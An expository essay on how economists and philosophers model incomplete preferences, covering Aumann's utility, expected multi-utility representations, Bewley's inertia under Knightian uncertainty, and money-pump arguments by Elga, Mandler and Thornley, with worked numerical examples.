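# How economists model incomplete preferences in sequential choice: Aumann, Bewley and Mandler

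## Can preferences with gaps be represented by utility?

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one to the other nor regard the two as equally good. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the standard theory of choice under risk its modern form in the 1940s, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if they had assigned a number, a utility, to every outcome and picked the option with the highest expected utility. One of those axioms, completeness, excludes incomplete preferences by requiring the agent to rank every pair of options. Economists have since worked out how much of the theory remains without it. Robert Aumann began this work in 1962, Truman Bewley proposed a rule of behaviour for agents with incomplete preferences in 1986, and Michael Mandler asked in the 2000s whether behaviour of that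 kind harms the agent over a series of choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote their remark that it is "very dubious" whether an idealisation that includes completeness is appropriate or even convenient. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give an ordinary example of a choice that prompts this doubt. A patient must choose between one treatment that should give 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and another that should give 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient can do this calculation correctly and still be unable to say which treatment they prefer.

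### Indifference and incomparability

Economists usually start with a relation x ≽ y, which means that the agent considers x at least as good as y. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the agent prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the options are incomparable. A relation is complete when no pair is incomparable, and transitive when x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z.

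Indifference and incomparability can look alike, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine Patricia, who is choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker and thinks neither better. If the two lives were exactly equal for her, then by transitivity anything better than one would also be better than the other, so an extra $1,000 of salary as an artist would make her prefer that life. It does not, so the lives are incomparable for her. Karni and Vierø, who start from strict preference, define indifference in much the same way, saying that two options are indifferent when exactly the same things are preferable to each of them.

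For example, suppose the agent gives every option two utility scores, one for creative freedom and one for security, and counts one option as at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both. The agent compares lotteries in the same way, using the expected value of each score. The last two columns of the table, used later, combine the scores into a single number.

| Option | Freedom | Security | Sum | Freedom + 3 × security |
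|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| A− | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

A+ is preferred to A, and A is preferred to A−. B is incomparable with all three because it scores lower on freedom and higher on security than each of them. C is incomparable with A and B, but A+ is preferred to C.

Much of the dispute about whether preferences with gaps are rational concerns money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers, known to the agent in advance, that leaves the agent with something worse than they could have kept or obtained. In the textbook example, the agent has cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. It is an open question whether an agent with gaps can be money-pumped too.

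### Aumann's single utility

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) granted that all the axioms of utility theory misdescribe real people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how a rational person ought to choose. Some comparisons concern situations the person will never face, and others are too complicated to judge honestly. He also gave an everyday example. Someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, and prefer the lottery when the odds are reversed. That person may still be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the two are equally good, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires anyone to do so.

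He kept versions of the remaining axioms. Preferences are transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself. They also satisfy independence, so p ≽ q exactly when the same ranking holds after mixing both lotteries, in the same proportion, with any third lottery r, because a chance of r common to both sides should make no difference. The last axiom is a weak continuity condition: if mixing x into y, in however small a proportion, always gives something preferable to z, then the agent does not prefer z to y. This excludes agents for whom one consideration matters infinitely more than another, so that the tiniest amount of it reverses a ranking.

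From these axioms Aumann derived a utility function for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Write E(p, u) for the expected value of u under the lottery p. There is then a function u such that

- if p ≻ q, then E(p, u) > E(q, u);
- if the agent is indifferent between p and q, then E(p, u) = E(q, u).

The function is linear in probabilities, as in the standard theory. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls it an Aumann utility and explains that its main use is to find maximal options. An option is maximal in a set when the agent prefers nothing else in the set to it. Any option that maximises an Aumann utility over a set is maximal there, because anything the agent preferred to it would have a higher expected utility. Maximising the function therefore always finds at least one option the agent could reasonably take. As McCarthy and colleagues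 note, Aumann showed that his continuity condition does not guarantee that such a function exists when the space has uncountably many dimensions.

A higher utility no longer implies a preference. Real numbers are completely ordered and the agent's preferences are not, so some differences in utility don't correspond to any preference. In the example, the sum of the two scores is an Aumann utility. It assigns 7 to both A and B, though the agent is not indifferent between them, and 9 to A+, though the agent does not prefer A+ to B. Someone who saw only the sums would mistakenly conclude that the agent had complete preferences, with a settled exchange rate between freedom and security.

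The sum is only one of the functions consistent with all the agent's preferences. Tripling the weight on security gives another, which ranks B above A+, by 17 to 15. Two Aumann utilities for the same agent can rank the same pair of options in opposite orders, whereas in the standard theory an agent's utility functions differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

In a correction also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reports that the original paper's Theorem B is false as stated and gives two ways to repair it. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or under either of two stronger continuity assumptions. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. The existence of a single utility for finitely many outcomes does not depend on either theorem. The first repair is interesting in hindsight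 because later economists put orders defined jointly by several linear functions at the centre of the theory.

### A set of utilities

If one function keeps too little information, the natural remedy is to use several. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2004, gave the conditions under which this works for lotteries. There is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

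p ≽ q exactly when, for each u in U, E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u).

This is an expected multi-utility representation. It improves on Aumann's because "exactly when" lets one read the formula in both directions. In the example, U contains just the two scores, which rank A and B in opposite ways and do the same for A+ and B, so both pairs are incomparable. The agent is indifferent between two options only when every function in U gives them the same value. Aumann's single number gave a tie or an apparent preference where the agent had a gap, whereas the set U represents the gap. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) state the link with the standard theory in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*. With finitely many outcomes, preferences are complete exactly when a single function can serve as U.

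The theorem has three conditions beyond transitivity and reflexivity. The prizes must form a compact metric space, such as any finite list of prizes or the set of all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. Preferences must satisfy independence, and they must be continuous in a stronger sense than Aumann's. If p₁, p₂, p₃, … approach p, q₁, q₂, q₃, … approach q, and each pₙ is at least as good as its qₙ, then p must be at least as good as q.

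The idea of the proof is geometric, and it shows why the representation uses a set of utility functions. Independence means that whether p ≽ q holds depends only on the difference p − q, the direction of the move from q to p. It also means that the directions the agent accepts as no worse form a convex cone (adding two acceptable moves, or stretching one, gives another acceptable move). Continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is always the overlap of a family of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. For a complete agent, one half-space is enough. In the example, the acceptable moves are those that lower neither score, so they form the overlap of two half-spaces.

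More than one set U can represent the same preferences. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, writes ⟨U⟩ for everything one can build from U by multiplying its members by positive numbers, adding constants, averaging the results and taking limits. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same ⟨U⟩. Adding the sum of the freedom and security scores to U leaves the preferences unchanged, because an option that scores at least as high on both also has at least as high a sum. Replacing the security score with the sum would remove the gap between A and B. The agent would prefer A, because A would beat B on freedom and tie with it on the sum.

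The technical conditions matter. Dubra and colleagues left open whether weaker ones would suffice. McCarthy and colleagues showed that, with infinitely many prizes, a weaker condition that concerns only mixtures of fixed lotteries cannot replace the strong continuity condition. Leonetti studied lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, drawn from an arbitrary set. The analogous theorem holds if that set is finite or countable, but for every uncountable set, some preferences satisfy the analogous axioms and have no such representation. None of these difficulties arises in the example, which has only five options.

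Unlike a single Aumann utility, a function in U may give two options the same value when the agent strictly prefers one of them. For example, the agent prefers A+ to C, but both score 3 for security. Someone who maximised only the security score could therefore choose C when A+ was available. Evren therefore looked for sets in which every function is an Aumann utility. Such sets exist, but for a different class of preferences. Except in trivial cases, preferences represented by one of Evren's compact sets fail the continuity condition of Dubra and colleagues.

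U can also be interpreted in more than one way. Leonetti describes an agent who is unsure of their future tastes, with one function for each taste they might have. Leonetti also mentions decision makers that are groups and act only when all members agree. In both cases the gaps come from tastes. They can also come from beliefs, as in Bewley's model, where the agent holds several probability distributions at once.

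### The coin flip between A and B

Every representation of this kind implies independence, which Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues is too strong a requirement for an agent with gaps. Suppose the agent can choose either C or a fair coin flip that yields A on heads and B on tails. Under the two functions in U, the flip has expected scores of (3.5, 3.5) and C has (3, 3), so the agent prefers the flip. Yet the agent prefers neither A nor B to C. If they choose the flip, they are certain to end up with something they do not prefer to C.

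Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance forbids this pattern. It requires that an agent who prefers lottery f to lottery g also prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. For complete preferences this is nearly a truism, because it amounts to the claim that if every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, then g is at least as good as f.

Lederman's main impossibility result shows that the same problem arises under a much weaker assumption than valuing the flip at its average scores. A lottery is unidimensional if all its outcomes agree on one of the two scores. Lederman assumes only that the agent values unidimensional lotteries at their average. His proof runs as follows, using the numbers from the example.

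1. A coin flip between (1, 3) and (5, 3) is exactly as good as (3, 3), which is C. So is a coin flip between (3, 1) and (3, 5).
2. By independence, an even four-way lottery over (1, 3), (5, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 5) is also exactly as good as C.
3. Improve two of the prizes, (1, 3) to (1, 5) and (3, 1) to (5, 1). By independence the new lottery is better than the old one, and so better than C.
4. Regroup the prizes. An even chance of (1, 5) or (3, 5) is as good as (2, 5), which is B. An even chance of (5, 3) or (5, 1) is as good as (5, 2), which is A.
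5. By independence again, the improved lottery is as good as a coin flip between A and B. The agent therefore prefers that flip to C.

So these conditions cannot all hold on a rich enough set of outcomes: higher scores are better, trade-offs between the scores leave gaps in the agent's preferences, the agent values unidimensional lotteries at their average, and the agent's preferences satisfy independence and Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the conflict remains if the agent accepts some trade-offs between the scores, or is averse to risk within a single score. The proof requires that A and B are both incomparable with C, and that some average of A and B is better than C.

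Lederman would give up independence. He constructs a consistent theory in which an agent values a lottery at its average scores when all its outcomes are comparable. The agent therefore values a coin flip between (5, 5) and (2, 2) at (3.5, 3.5) and prefers it to C. The flip between A and B has the same averages, but the theory does not require the agent to prefer it to C, because A and B are incomparable. The distinction makes sense because an average discards information about which scores occur together. The theory has no simple formula like the one from Dubra and colleagues, and Lederman concedes that its violations of independence are of a new kind and need a new justification. The usual one, that people value a guaranteed minimum, does not seem to apply to them.

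A defender of independence can reject Negative Dominance instead. On this view, the agent's preferences have gaps because the agent hasn't settled between two complete rankings, one by freedom and one by security. Both rankings put the coin flip above C, so an agent who didn't prefer the coin flip would go against every ranking they take seriously. Tarsney, Lederman and colleagues think this is the most natural reply for people committed to incomparability, especially those who understand it as indeterminacy between complete rankings. This reply seems to me less compelling for an agent whose gaps have some other source.

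A defender can also keep both axioms and drop the assumption about unidimensional lotteries. Lederman proves that this is consistent, using a very large U that includes step functions. One such function gives 1 to any outcome with at least 3 on both scores and 0 to everything else. C gets 1, while A, B and every lottery between them get 0, so the flip is no longer preferable to C. But the theory then rules out an agent who is risk-neutral about each score, and Lederman thinks a rational agent may well be like that.

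Tarsney and colleagues go further and use Negative Dominance as a premise in an argument against incomparability itself. Suppose a coin flip determines what lives two people get. In the first lottery, it decides which of them gets life A and which gets life B. In the second, both get A+ on heads and both get B on tails. Both lotteries give each person an even chance of B, but the second replaces their even chance of A with an even chance of A+, so it looks better for everyone. But if A and B are incomparable, each possible result of the second lottery is plausibly incomparable with each possible result of the first, and Negative Dominance then implies that the second lottery is not better. One way to avoid this conflict is to deny that A and B are incomparable. However, the argument also relies on a principle about what is good for groups of people, and Tarsney and colleagues allow that one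 can reject Negative Dominance instead.

The coin flip also affects which options an agent with gaps in its preferences may choose. When only A, B and C are on offer, C is maximal, since the agent prefers neither of the others to it. But C does not maximize any Aumann utility, because it can match A only if security weighs at least twice as much as freedom, and can match B only if freedom weighs at least twice as much as security. If the agent can also toss a coin between A and B, C is no longer maximal, because the agent prefers the coin toss to it.

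The theory gives no such guidance for choosing between A and B themselves. Suppose the agent holds A and someone offers B in exchange. One function in U ranks A higher and the other ranks B higher. Adding the scores with equal weights produces a tie, and tripling the weight on security favours B, but the agent's preferences don't determine which weights to use. The representation describes the gap exactly but doesn't settle whether the agent trades.

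## What does Bewley's agent do when it cannot compare?

Bewley's agent keeps what it has when it cannot compare the options. In the example above, an agent holding either A or B turns down the other. The rule is less clear when offers come one after another, because the agent could apply it to each offer or to the series as a whole.

### Risk, uncertainty and many priors

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities of the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they do not. *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2012) gives car accidents as an example of risk and the bankruptcy of a single BB-rated firm as an example of uncertainty.

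Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, expressed this distinction by removing completeness from a standard framework that Aumann had developed with Francis Anscombe. The agent in this framework chooses between acts. An act assigns a lottery to every possible state of the world, and the agent must judge for themselves how likely the states are. With completeness, the axioms yield one utility function and one probability distribution over states. Without it, they yield one utility function u and a set P of distributions, called priors, such that

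f ≻ g exactly when, for every p in P, E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)].

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f if p gives the true probabilities. The formula resembles the multi-utility representation, but with several priors instead of several utility functions. *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* (Rigotti 2001) explains that if P has only one member, preferences are complete and the agent faces only risk. The larger the set, the more uncertainty the agent perceives.

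Bewley's preferences are usually incomplete because f is at least as good as g only if every prior supports that ranking. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) compares them with "justifiable" preferences, under which the support of at least one prior is enough. Justifiable preferences are complete but, unlike Bewley's, not transitive.

Knight might not have accepted this reading of his distinction. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) cite earlier research showing that Knight thought people have what amount to precise probabilities even under uncertainty. The formula does not specify how large P should be. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) later defined a standardised degree of uncertainty aversion and assigned each degree a set of priors over the parameters of a regression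 model.

### The inertia assumption

Bewley's second step was the inertia assumption. The agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it.

For example, suppose the agent thinks the probability p of some event could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Their utility is linear in money, so they care only about expected winnings, and they currently hold no bets. A bet that wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 otherwise has an expected value of 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10. The table gives the expected values of this bet and some others at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7.

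| Offer | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.7 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $15 or lose $10, betting on the event | −$2.50 | +$7.50 | Refuse |
| Win $15 or lose $10, betting against it | +$7.50 | −$2.50 | Refuse |
| Win $25 or lose $10, betting on the event | +$0.50 | +$14.50 | Accept |
| A coin flip to decide which $15 bet to take | +$2.50 | +$2.50 | Accept |
| Both $15 bets together | +$5.00 | +$5.00 | Accept |

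An agent with a single prior of 0.5 would accept all five offers. Bewley's agent refuses the first two because each has a negative expected value under some prior, but accepts a coin flip between them, just as the agent in the earlier example preferred the flip between A and B to C.

Preferences alone would not predict the two refusals. If an agent with incomplete preferences chooses x when y is available, an observer can conclude only that the agent does not prefer y to x. Rigotti explains that with inertia, if y was the status quo and the agent chose x, the observer can conclude that the agent prefers x to y. The observer still learns nothing about how x compares with a third option z that the agent also passed over.

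In an application by Rigotti, inertia changes the conditions under which a pay scheme can secure hard work. An employer cannot observe a worker's effort, and the worker has only imprecise beliefs about how effort affects output. Without inertia, the scheme works only if the worker prefers hard work to every alternative. No scheme can achieve this if the worker's set of beliefs about the results of working hard overlaps with the set for slacking. With inertia, the worker must prefer hard work to turning the job down, and each alternative must be either worse than hard work or incomparable with turning the job down.

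Inertia also makes choices depend on where the agent starts. Someone without the first $15 bet would need a payment of more than $2.50 to take it on, but once they held it they would not sell it for less than $7.50. Bewley's agent therefore differs from a pessimist who follows the maxmin rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the agent's priors. A maxmin agent who held the bet would give it away for nothing, since its lowest expected value is −$2.50, but Bewley's agent would keep it. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, cites an experiment in which people given a gamble with unknown odds tended to keep it even when they could exchange it for one with known odds. That fits inertia better than pessimism, though it doesn't show that people are right to behave this way.

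The published version of Bewley's paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), presents three precise versions of inertia and defends the assumption as rational. Economists who use the assumption differ over its details. Rigotti takes the status quo to be what the agent planned to do before the new option appeared, whereas Dana and Riedel take it to be the goods the agent starts with. Dana and Riedel also require a strict preference for any change, while an earlier market model by Rigotti and Chris Shannon required only that the change be at least as good. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, defends inertia as a form of caution, since there is little reason to change position without knowing whether the change is an improvement. But Rigotti, who relies on the assumption, calls it "somewhat arbitrary".

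It also doesn't always determine what the agent chooses. If the agent can have either the $25 bet or the coin flip, both are better than nothing and neither is better than the other. Ortoleva fills this gap by starting from behaviour instead of assuming incompleteness. He posits a preference ranking for each possible status quo and one for when there is none, and assumes that making an option the status quo never makes the agent less inclined to choose it. With more standard axioms, this implies that the agent leaves the status quo only for something better under every prior in a set. To choose among several such improvements, the agent combines the expected utilities from all the priors into one ranking. In a special case, the agent uses a single prior from inside the set. With a prior of 0.5, the $25 bet is worth $7.50 and the coin flip $2.50, so the agent takes the bet.

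### Plans and markets over time

In the sequel, *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (1987), Bewley studied programs, which are plans for a whole series of choices, and asked how an agent can find a maximal one. Economists usually find optimal plans by dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. Bewley developed an analogue that he called maxmin programming. Worst cases are useful here because a program with the highest possible minimum expected utility across the priors is always maximal. If another program had a higher expected utility under every prior, its minimum would be higher too.

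Bewley also showed that the agent may not need a detailed plan for every contingency. In certain circumstances, it can achieve a maximal program with a finite calculation in each period that ignores distant future states and perhaps unlikely contingencies. An agent who did this would behave much like a satisficer, who looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best. Having a set of priors need not make planning harder, because maximality is a more modest goal than optimality and many programs can be maximal at once.

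*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) considers an agent who starts with Bewley's preferences, updates every prior when new information arrives and then uses the maxmin rule to choose between options that the preferences still don't rank. The agent's later choices can conflict with their earlier ones. To prevent this, the paper proposes replacing the original preferences with even more incomplete ones.

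Inertia can also stop people from trading. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, studied agents with Bewley's preferences in a market without a time dimension, and Dana and Riedel extended the analysis to many periods. In their main example, two risk-averse people have incomes that always move in opposite directions by equal amounts, so pooling them would cancel out all the fluctuations. Each income has a risky part, whose probabilities everyone knows, and an uncertain part, whose average change per period could be anything from −κ to κ, where κ measures the amount of uncertainty.

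In every equilibrium, the two people insure each other fully against the risky part, because replacing any remaining risk with its average would make both of them better off under every prior. They might leave the uncertain part uninsured, because each person compares a trade with their initial income under every prior, including the most optimistic one. Under that prior, keeping the initial income gives an expected utility of −exp((1 − κ)t) in period t, while full insurance gives −1, so keeping the income is better once κ exceeds 1. Full insurance is then no longer an equilibrium with inertia, and there is an equilibrium in which the two people do not trade the uncertain part.

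Two maxmin agents with the same priors would insure fully at every level of uncertainty, so pessimism does not explain the freeze. The model also doesn't predict a particular amount of trade. Dana and Riedel show that there are infinitely many equilibria with inertia on both sides of the threshold. The frozen market is still efficient by the participants' own preferences, since no reallocation would be better for one of them and at least as good for the other.

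### Two bets in a row

When offers come in a series, inertia can lead to a result that is worse under every prior. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines an agent who is offered the two $15 bets in the table in quick succession. The agent knows that both offers are coming and that their opinion about the event will not change in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, because one wins $15 and the other loses $10. Elga's central premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of them.

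Elga's agent has probabilities from 10 to 80 percent, but a range from 30 to 70 percent gives the same result. Elga argues against rules that permit the agent to refuse both bets, and he does not discuss Bewley. Inertia, applied to each offer separately, requires the agent to refuse both. The agent refuses the first bet because it might have a negative expected value, refuses the second for the same reason, and so forgoes the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

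Foresight does not solve the problem if the status quo is whatever the agent holds at the time. Suppose the agent accepts the first bet. The second offer then lets them exchange a bet worth between −$2.50 and $7.50 for a certain $5. The agent cannot compare these, so they keep the first bet and refuse the second. An agent who foresees this refuses the first bet too, because they would be left with that bet alone, which they do not prefer to nothing.

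A maxmin agent with foresight does better. After accepting the first bet, it would accept the second, because a certain $5 is better than a worst case of −$2.50. The first choice is therefore effectively between $5 and nothing. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that the maxmin rule escapes his argument, but adds that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) shows that the same defence fails for permissive rules, because an agent who follows one may either accept or refuse the second bet even after accepting the first, and so cannot predict what they will do.

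Bewley's agent can also avoid this problem by applying inertia to whole plans. There are four plans: refuse both bets, accept only the first, accept only the second, or accept both. If refusing both is the status quo, the agent adopts the plan to accept both, because it is the only one they prefer to the status quo. Rigotti defines the status quo as planned behaviour, so this plan becomes the new status quo. When the second offer arrives, the agent would abandon the plan only for something they preferred. Keeping the first bet alone is incomparable with the sure $5 from accepting both, so they accept the second bet.

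Elga rejects a similar proposal, which requires an agent who refuses the first bet to plan to accept the second. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money, in two situations. In one, she has refused the first bet and is considering the second. In the other, she is offered only the second. The monetary consequences are the same in both, so Elga argues that rationality cannot require her to choose differently. If Sally does not mind breaking her plans, he sees no more reason to forbid it than to forbid breaking mirrors.

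One can adapt this objection to Bewley's agent. Imagine two people who hold the first bet. One planned to accept both bets, and the other received the first bet as a gift and planned to keep it. Under inertia for plans, the first person accepts the second bet and the other refuses it, although they face the same payoffs and have the same beliefs. A defender of Bewley can answer that inertia always lets the status quo affect choice, so anyone who accepts inertia has already denied that only future payoffs matter. This answer is consistent, but it makes the defence of the two-bet plan depend on the defence of inertia. Philosophers discuss the same issue as resolute choice.

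Other replies require larger concessions. The agent could treat the event as having a probability of exactly 0.5, the midpoint of the range, and accept both bets. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it should not dictate exact betting odds either. The agent could instead narrow their range of probabilities after refusing the first bet so that the second looks good, but then they would change their opinion about the event without new evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this position and can only invite readers to imagine the case vividly. When the agent knows both offers in advance and cares only about money, it is hard to see refusing both as rational.

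### Does the argument against ambiguity aversion apply?

In a draft dated January 2026 and forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Elga and Gustafsson argue that agents who treat ambiguous evidence differently from unambiguous evidence are open to money pumps. Their main argument assumes complete and transitive preferences. It concerns an agent who would rather bet on a fair coin than on something obscure. For example, the agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet that there is extraterrestrial life, and a bet on tails to a bet that there is none.

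Suppose the agent will learn whether "the coin landed heads" and "there is extraterrestrial life" have the same truth value.

1. If they have the same truth value, a bet on heads and a bet on life pay the same, so the agent no longer prefers heads to life. Nor do they prefer tails to no life.
2. If exactly one is true, a bet on life pays the same as a bet on tails, and a bet on no life pays the same as a bet on heads.
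3. By completeness, on learning that exactly one is true, the agent must find tails at least as good as heads, or heads at least as good as tails.
4. If tails is at least as good, the preference for heads over life disappears whatever the agent learns. If heads is at least as good, the same happens to the preference for tails over no life.

The agent can therefore foresee that one of its preferences will disappear whatever it learns. Elga and Gustafsson construct a choice in which the agent accepts a small penalty to avoid the information, although it could have kept what it had without penalty.

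The argument does not apply to Bewley's agent. Step 3 needs completeness, and an agent who puts the probability of life anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, independently of the coin, will find heads and tails incomparable after learning that exactly one of the statements is true. Even the starting preferences, for heads over life and for tails over no life, are impossible under Bewley's formula, because the agent could hold both only if every prior made heads both more and less probable than life. Elga and Gustafsson name Bewley's model among the incomplete ones, for which they rely on separate money-pump arguments by Gustafsson.

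## Does keeping the status quo protect an agent from money pumps?

Economists usually count preferences as rational only if they are complete and transitive. In *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), Michael Mandler argued that rationality supports either property but not both at once, and that people who cling to the status quo do not harm themselves by doing so. Status quo maintenance, the rule behind Bewley's inertia assumption, means giving up what one has only for something one prefers. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), Mandler applied his argument to series of choices and found that this rule is safe in simple settings but not in more complex ones.

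### Two relations called preference

Mandler distinguishes an agent's psychological preferences, its own judgements of what is better for it, from its revealed preferences, the ranking an observer infers from its choices. Economists' argument for transitivity and their argument for completeness each work for only one of these relations.

The argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent with the textbook example's cyclic preferences will pay a little for each swap around the cycle, until it has what it started with and less money. It is then worse off by its own judgement, so it has a reason to keep its psychological preferences transitive.

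An agent has no similar reason to make its preferences complete. If it can't compare x with y, it has one fewer judgement that others can exploit. Incomplete preferences also don't always reflect ignorance. Mandler (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences*, argues that even a well-informed person with clear alternatives may have no best choice, because there may be no true preference to discover.

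The argument for completeness is that people have to choose. *Non-transitivity with no irrationality* (2007), a blog post about Mandler's 2001 essay, gives the example of a person who will get an electric shock unless they take one of two goods. They will take one, so an observer can always record a choice. The post defines a person as weakly preferring x to y if they choose x over y in at least some situations, and as strictly preferring x if they choose it whenever both are available. Revealed preferences defined this way are complete.

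The two arguments can't be combined. An agent forced to choose may take an option without judging it at least as good as the alternative, so its choice cannot fill the gaps in its psychological preferences. The money pump argument for transitive revealed preferences works only if intransitive choices always expose the agent to harm, and Mandler denies that they do.

Settling that point requires a test of harm that does not assume the disputed axioms. Mandler's test is outcome rationality, which requires that an agent's series of choices never lead to a dominated outcome. An outcome is dominated if the agent prefers something else that was available through the same series. The test uses psychological preferences to compare the outcomes the agent could have reached. It does not require the choices along the way to fit into a single ranking.

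### From A to B to A−

In the earlier example, the agent prefers A to A− and cannot compare either with B. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A−. It knows about both offers from the start.

An agent that picks arbitrarily whenever it can't compare two options may accept both swaps. If it tosses a fair coin for each swap, it ends with A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 and A− with probability 1/4. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet A− is dominated because the agent could have kept A.

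In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a repeating version of the money pump. The agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B to B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again. As long as it keeps accepting swaps between incomparable options, it loses ten cents a round.

An agent that maintains the status quo avoids both traps. It refuses to swap A for B, so it never receives the offer of A−. In the repeating version it also stays with A. If it had started with B, it would pay ten cents once for B+, which it prefers to B, and then keep it.

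Its choices still look odd when an observer puts them together:

- If it holds A− and someone offers B, it keeps A−.
- If it holds B and someone offers A, it keeps B.
- If it holds A− and someone offers A, it accepts, and if it holds A it refuses A−.

By the definitions above, the agent weakly prefers A− to B and B to A, but strictly prefers A to A−. These revealed preferences are intransitive, but they are not the agent's own judgements. An observer could not use them to lead the agent from A through B to A−, because the two weak preferences come from choices with different starting points. The agent chooses B over A only when it already has B, so an agent that starts with A never switches to B.

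The 2007 blog post gives an everyday example. A woman who cares about both comfort and the environment inherits a scooter and does not sell it to buy a bike. In another city, with the same money to spend, she might buy a bike instead of a scooter. If she owned a car, she might keep it rather than trade it for a bike, yet she would always choose a scooter over a car. She could make all these choices without changing her mind or making a trade she regrets.

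One might object that the agent is indifferent between options it cannot compare. Mandler replies that the label matters little, but that using it here makes indifference intransitive. The agent would be indifferent between A− and B, and between B and A, while preferring A to A−. He keeps the standard definition to avoid confusing this harmless pattern with cycles of strict preference, which expose people to money pumps.

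The protection also holds for longer series of offers. Since the agent swaps only for something it prefers, and its psychological preferences are transitive, it ends with either its original option or something better. It also never ends with something worse than an option it refused. If it preferred a refused option to its final holding, it would also have preferred that option to what it held when the offer came, because its holdings only improve, and so it would have accepted. The agent can therefore end with a dominated outcome only if it was never offered the better option, because that offer depended on a swap it had turned down.

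### From A to B to A+

Mandler concludes that status quo maintenance is outcome-rational in the simple environments that experimenters have used, but not in more complex ones. In a simple exchange experiment, a person receives an object and may swap it for another. They choose directly between the only two possible outcomes, so keeping the status quo cannot make them miss a better one. Adding a second offer that depends on the first is enough to make that possible.

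Suppose the agent again holds A and may swap it for B, but can then swap B for A+. It cannot compare A with B, so it refuses the first swap and ends with A. That outcome is dominated, since the agent prefers A+ to A and could have reached A+ by accepting both swaps.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) uses this sequence to argue against John Wentworth's suggestion that agents with incomplete preferences trade only for options they strictly prefer. This is the same rule as status quo maintenance. Thornley accepts that it works in the first sequence but objects that it fails in the second.

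Foresight alone does not help here, for the same reason that it did not help Bewley's agent with the two $15 bets. B and A+ are incomparable, so the agent can predict that it would keep B if it accepted it. The first offer then amounts to a choice between A and B, and the agent stays with A. Foresight would help if the middle option were C, which the agent cannot compare with A but likes less than A+. The agent would then accept C because it could predict that it would trade C for A+.

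| Offers to an agent holding A | Result without foresight | Result with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| B for A, then A− for B | A | A |
| B for A, then A+ for B | A (dominated by A+) | A (dominated by A+) |
| C for A, then A+ for C | A (dominated by A+) | A+ |

In the first sequence, someone who trades with the arbitrary chooser can come away with A in return for A−, whereas the agent that keeps the status quo in the second row gives nothing away and only misses an improvement. Anyone who worries mainly about exploitation may find the second failure less troubling, but both agents fail by the standard of outcome rationality.

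Thornley points out that if an agent does not know what offers are coming, one can blame a bad result on its lack of knowledge instead of its preferences. This applies to an agent that turns down B without knowing that A+ would follow. The second sequence is a serious objection to the rule because the agent knows about A+ and still refuses the swap that leads to it.

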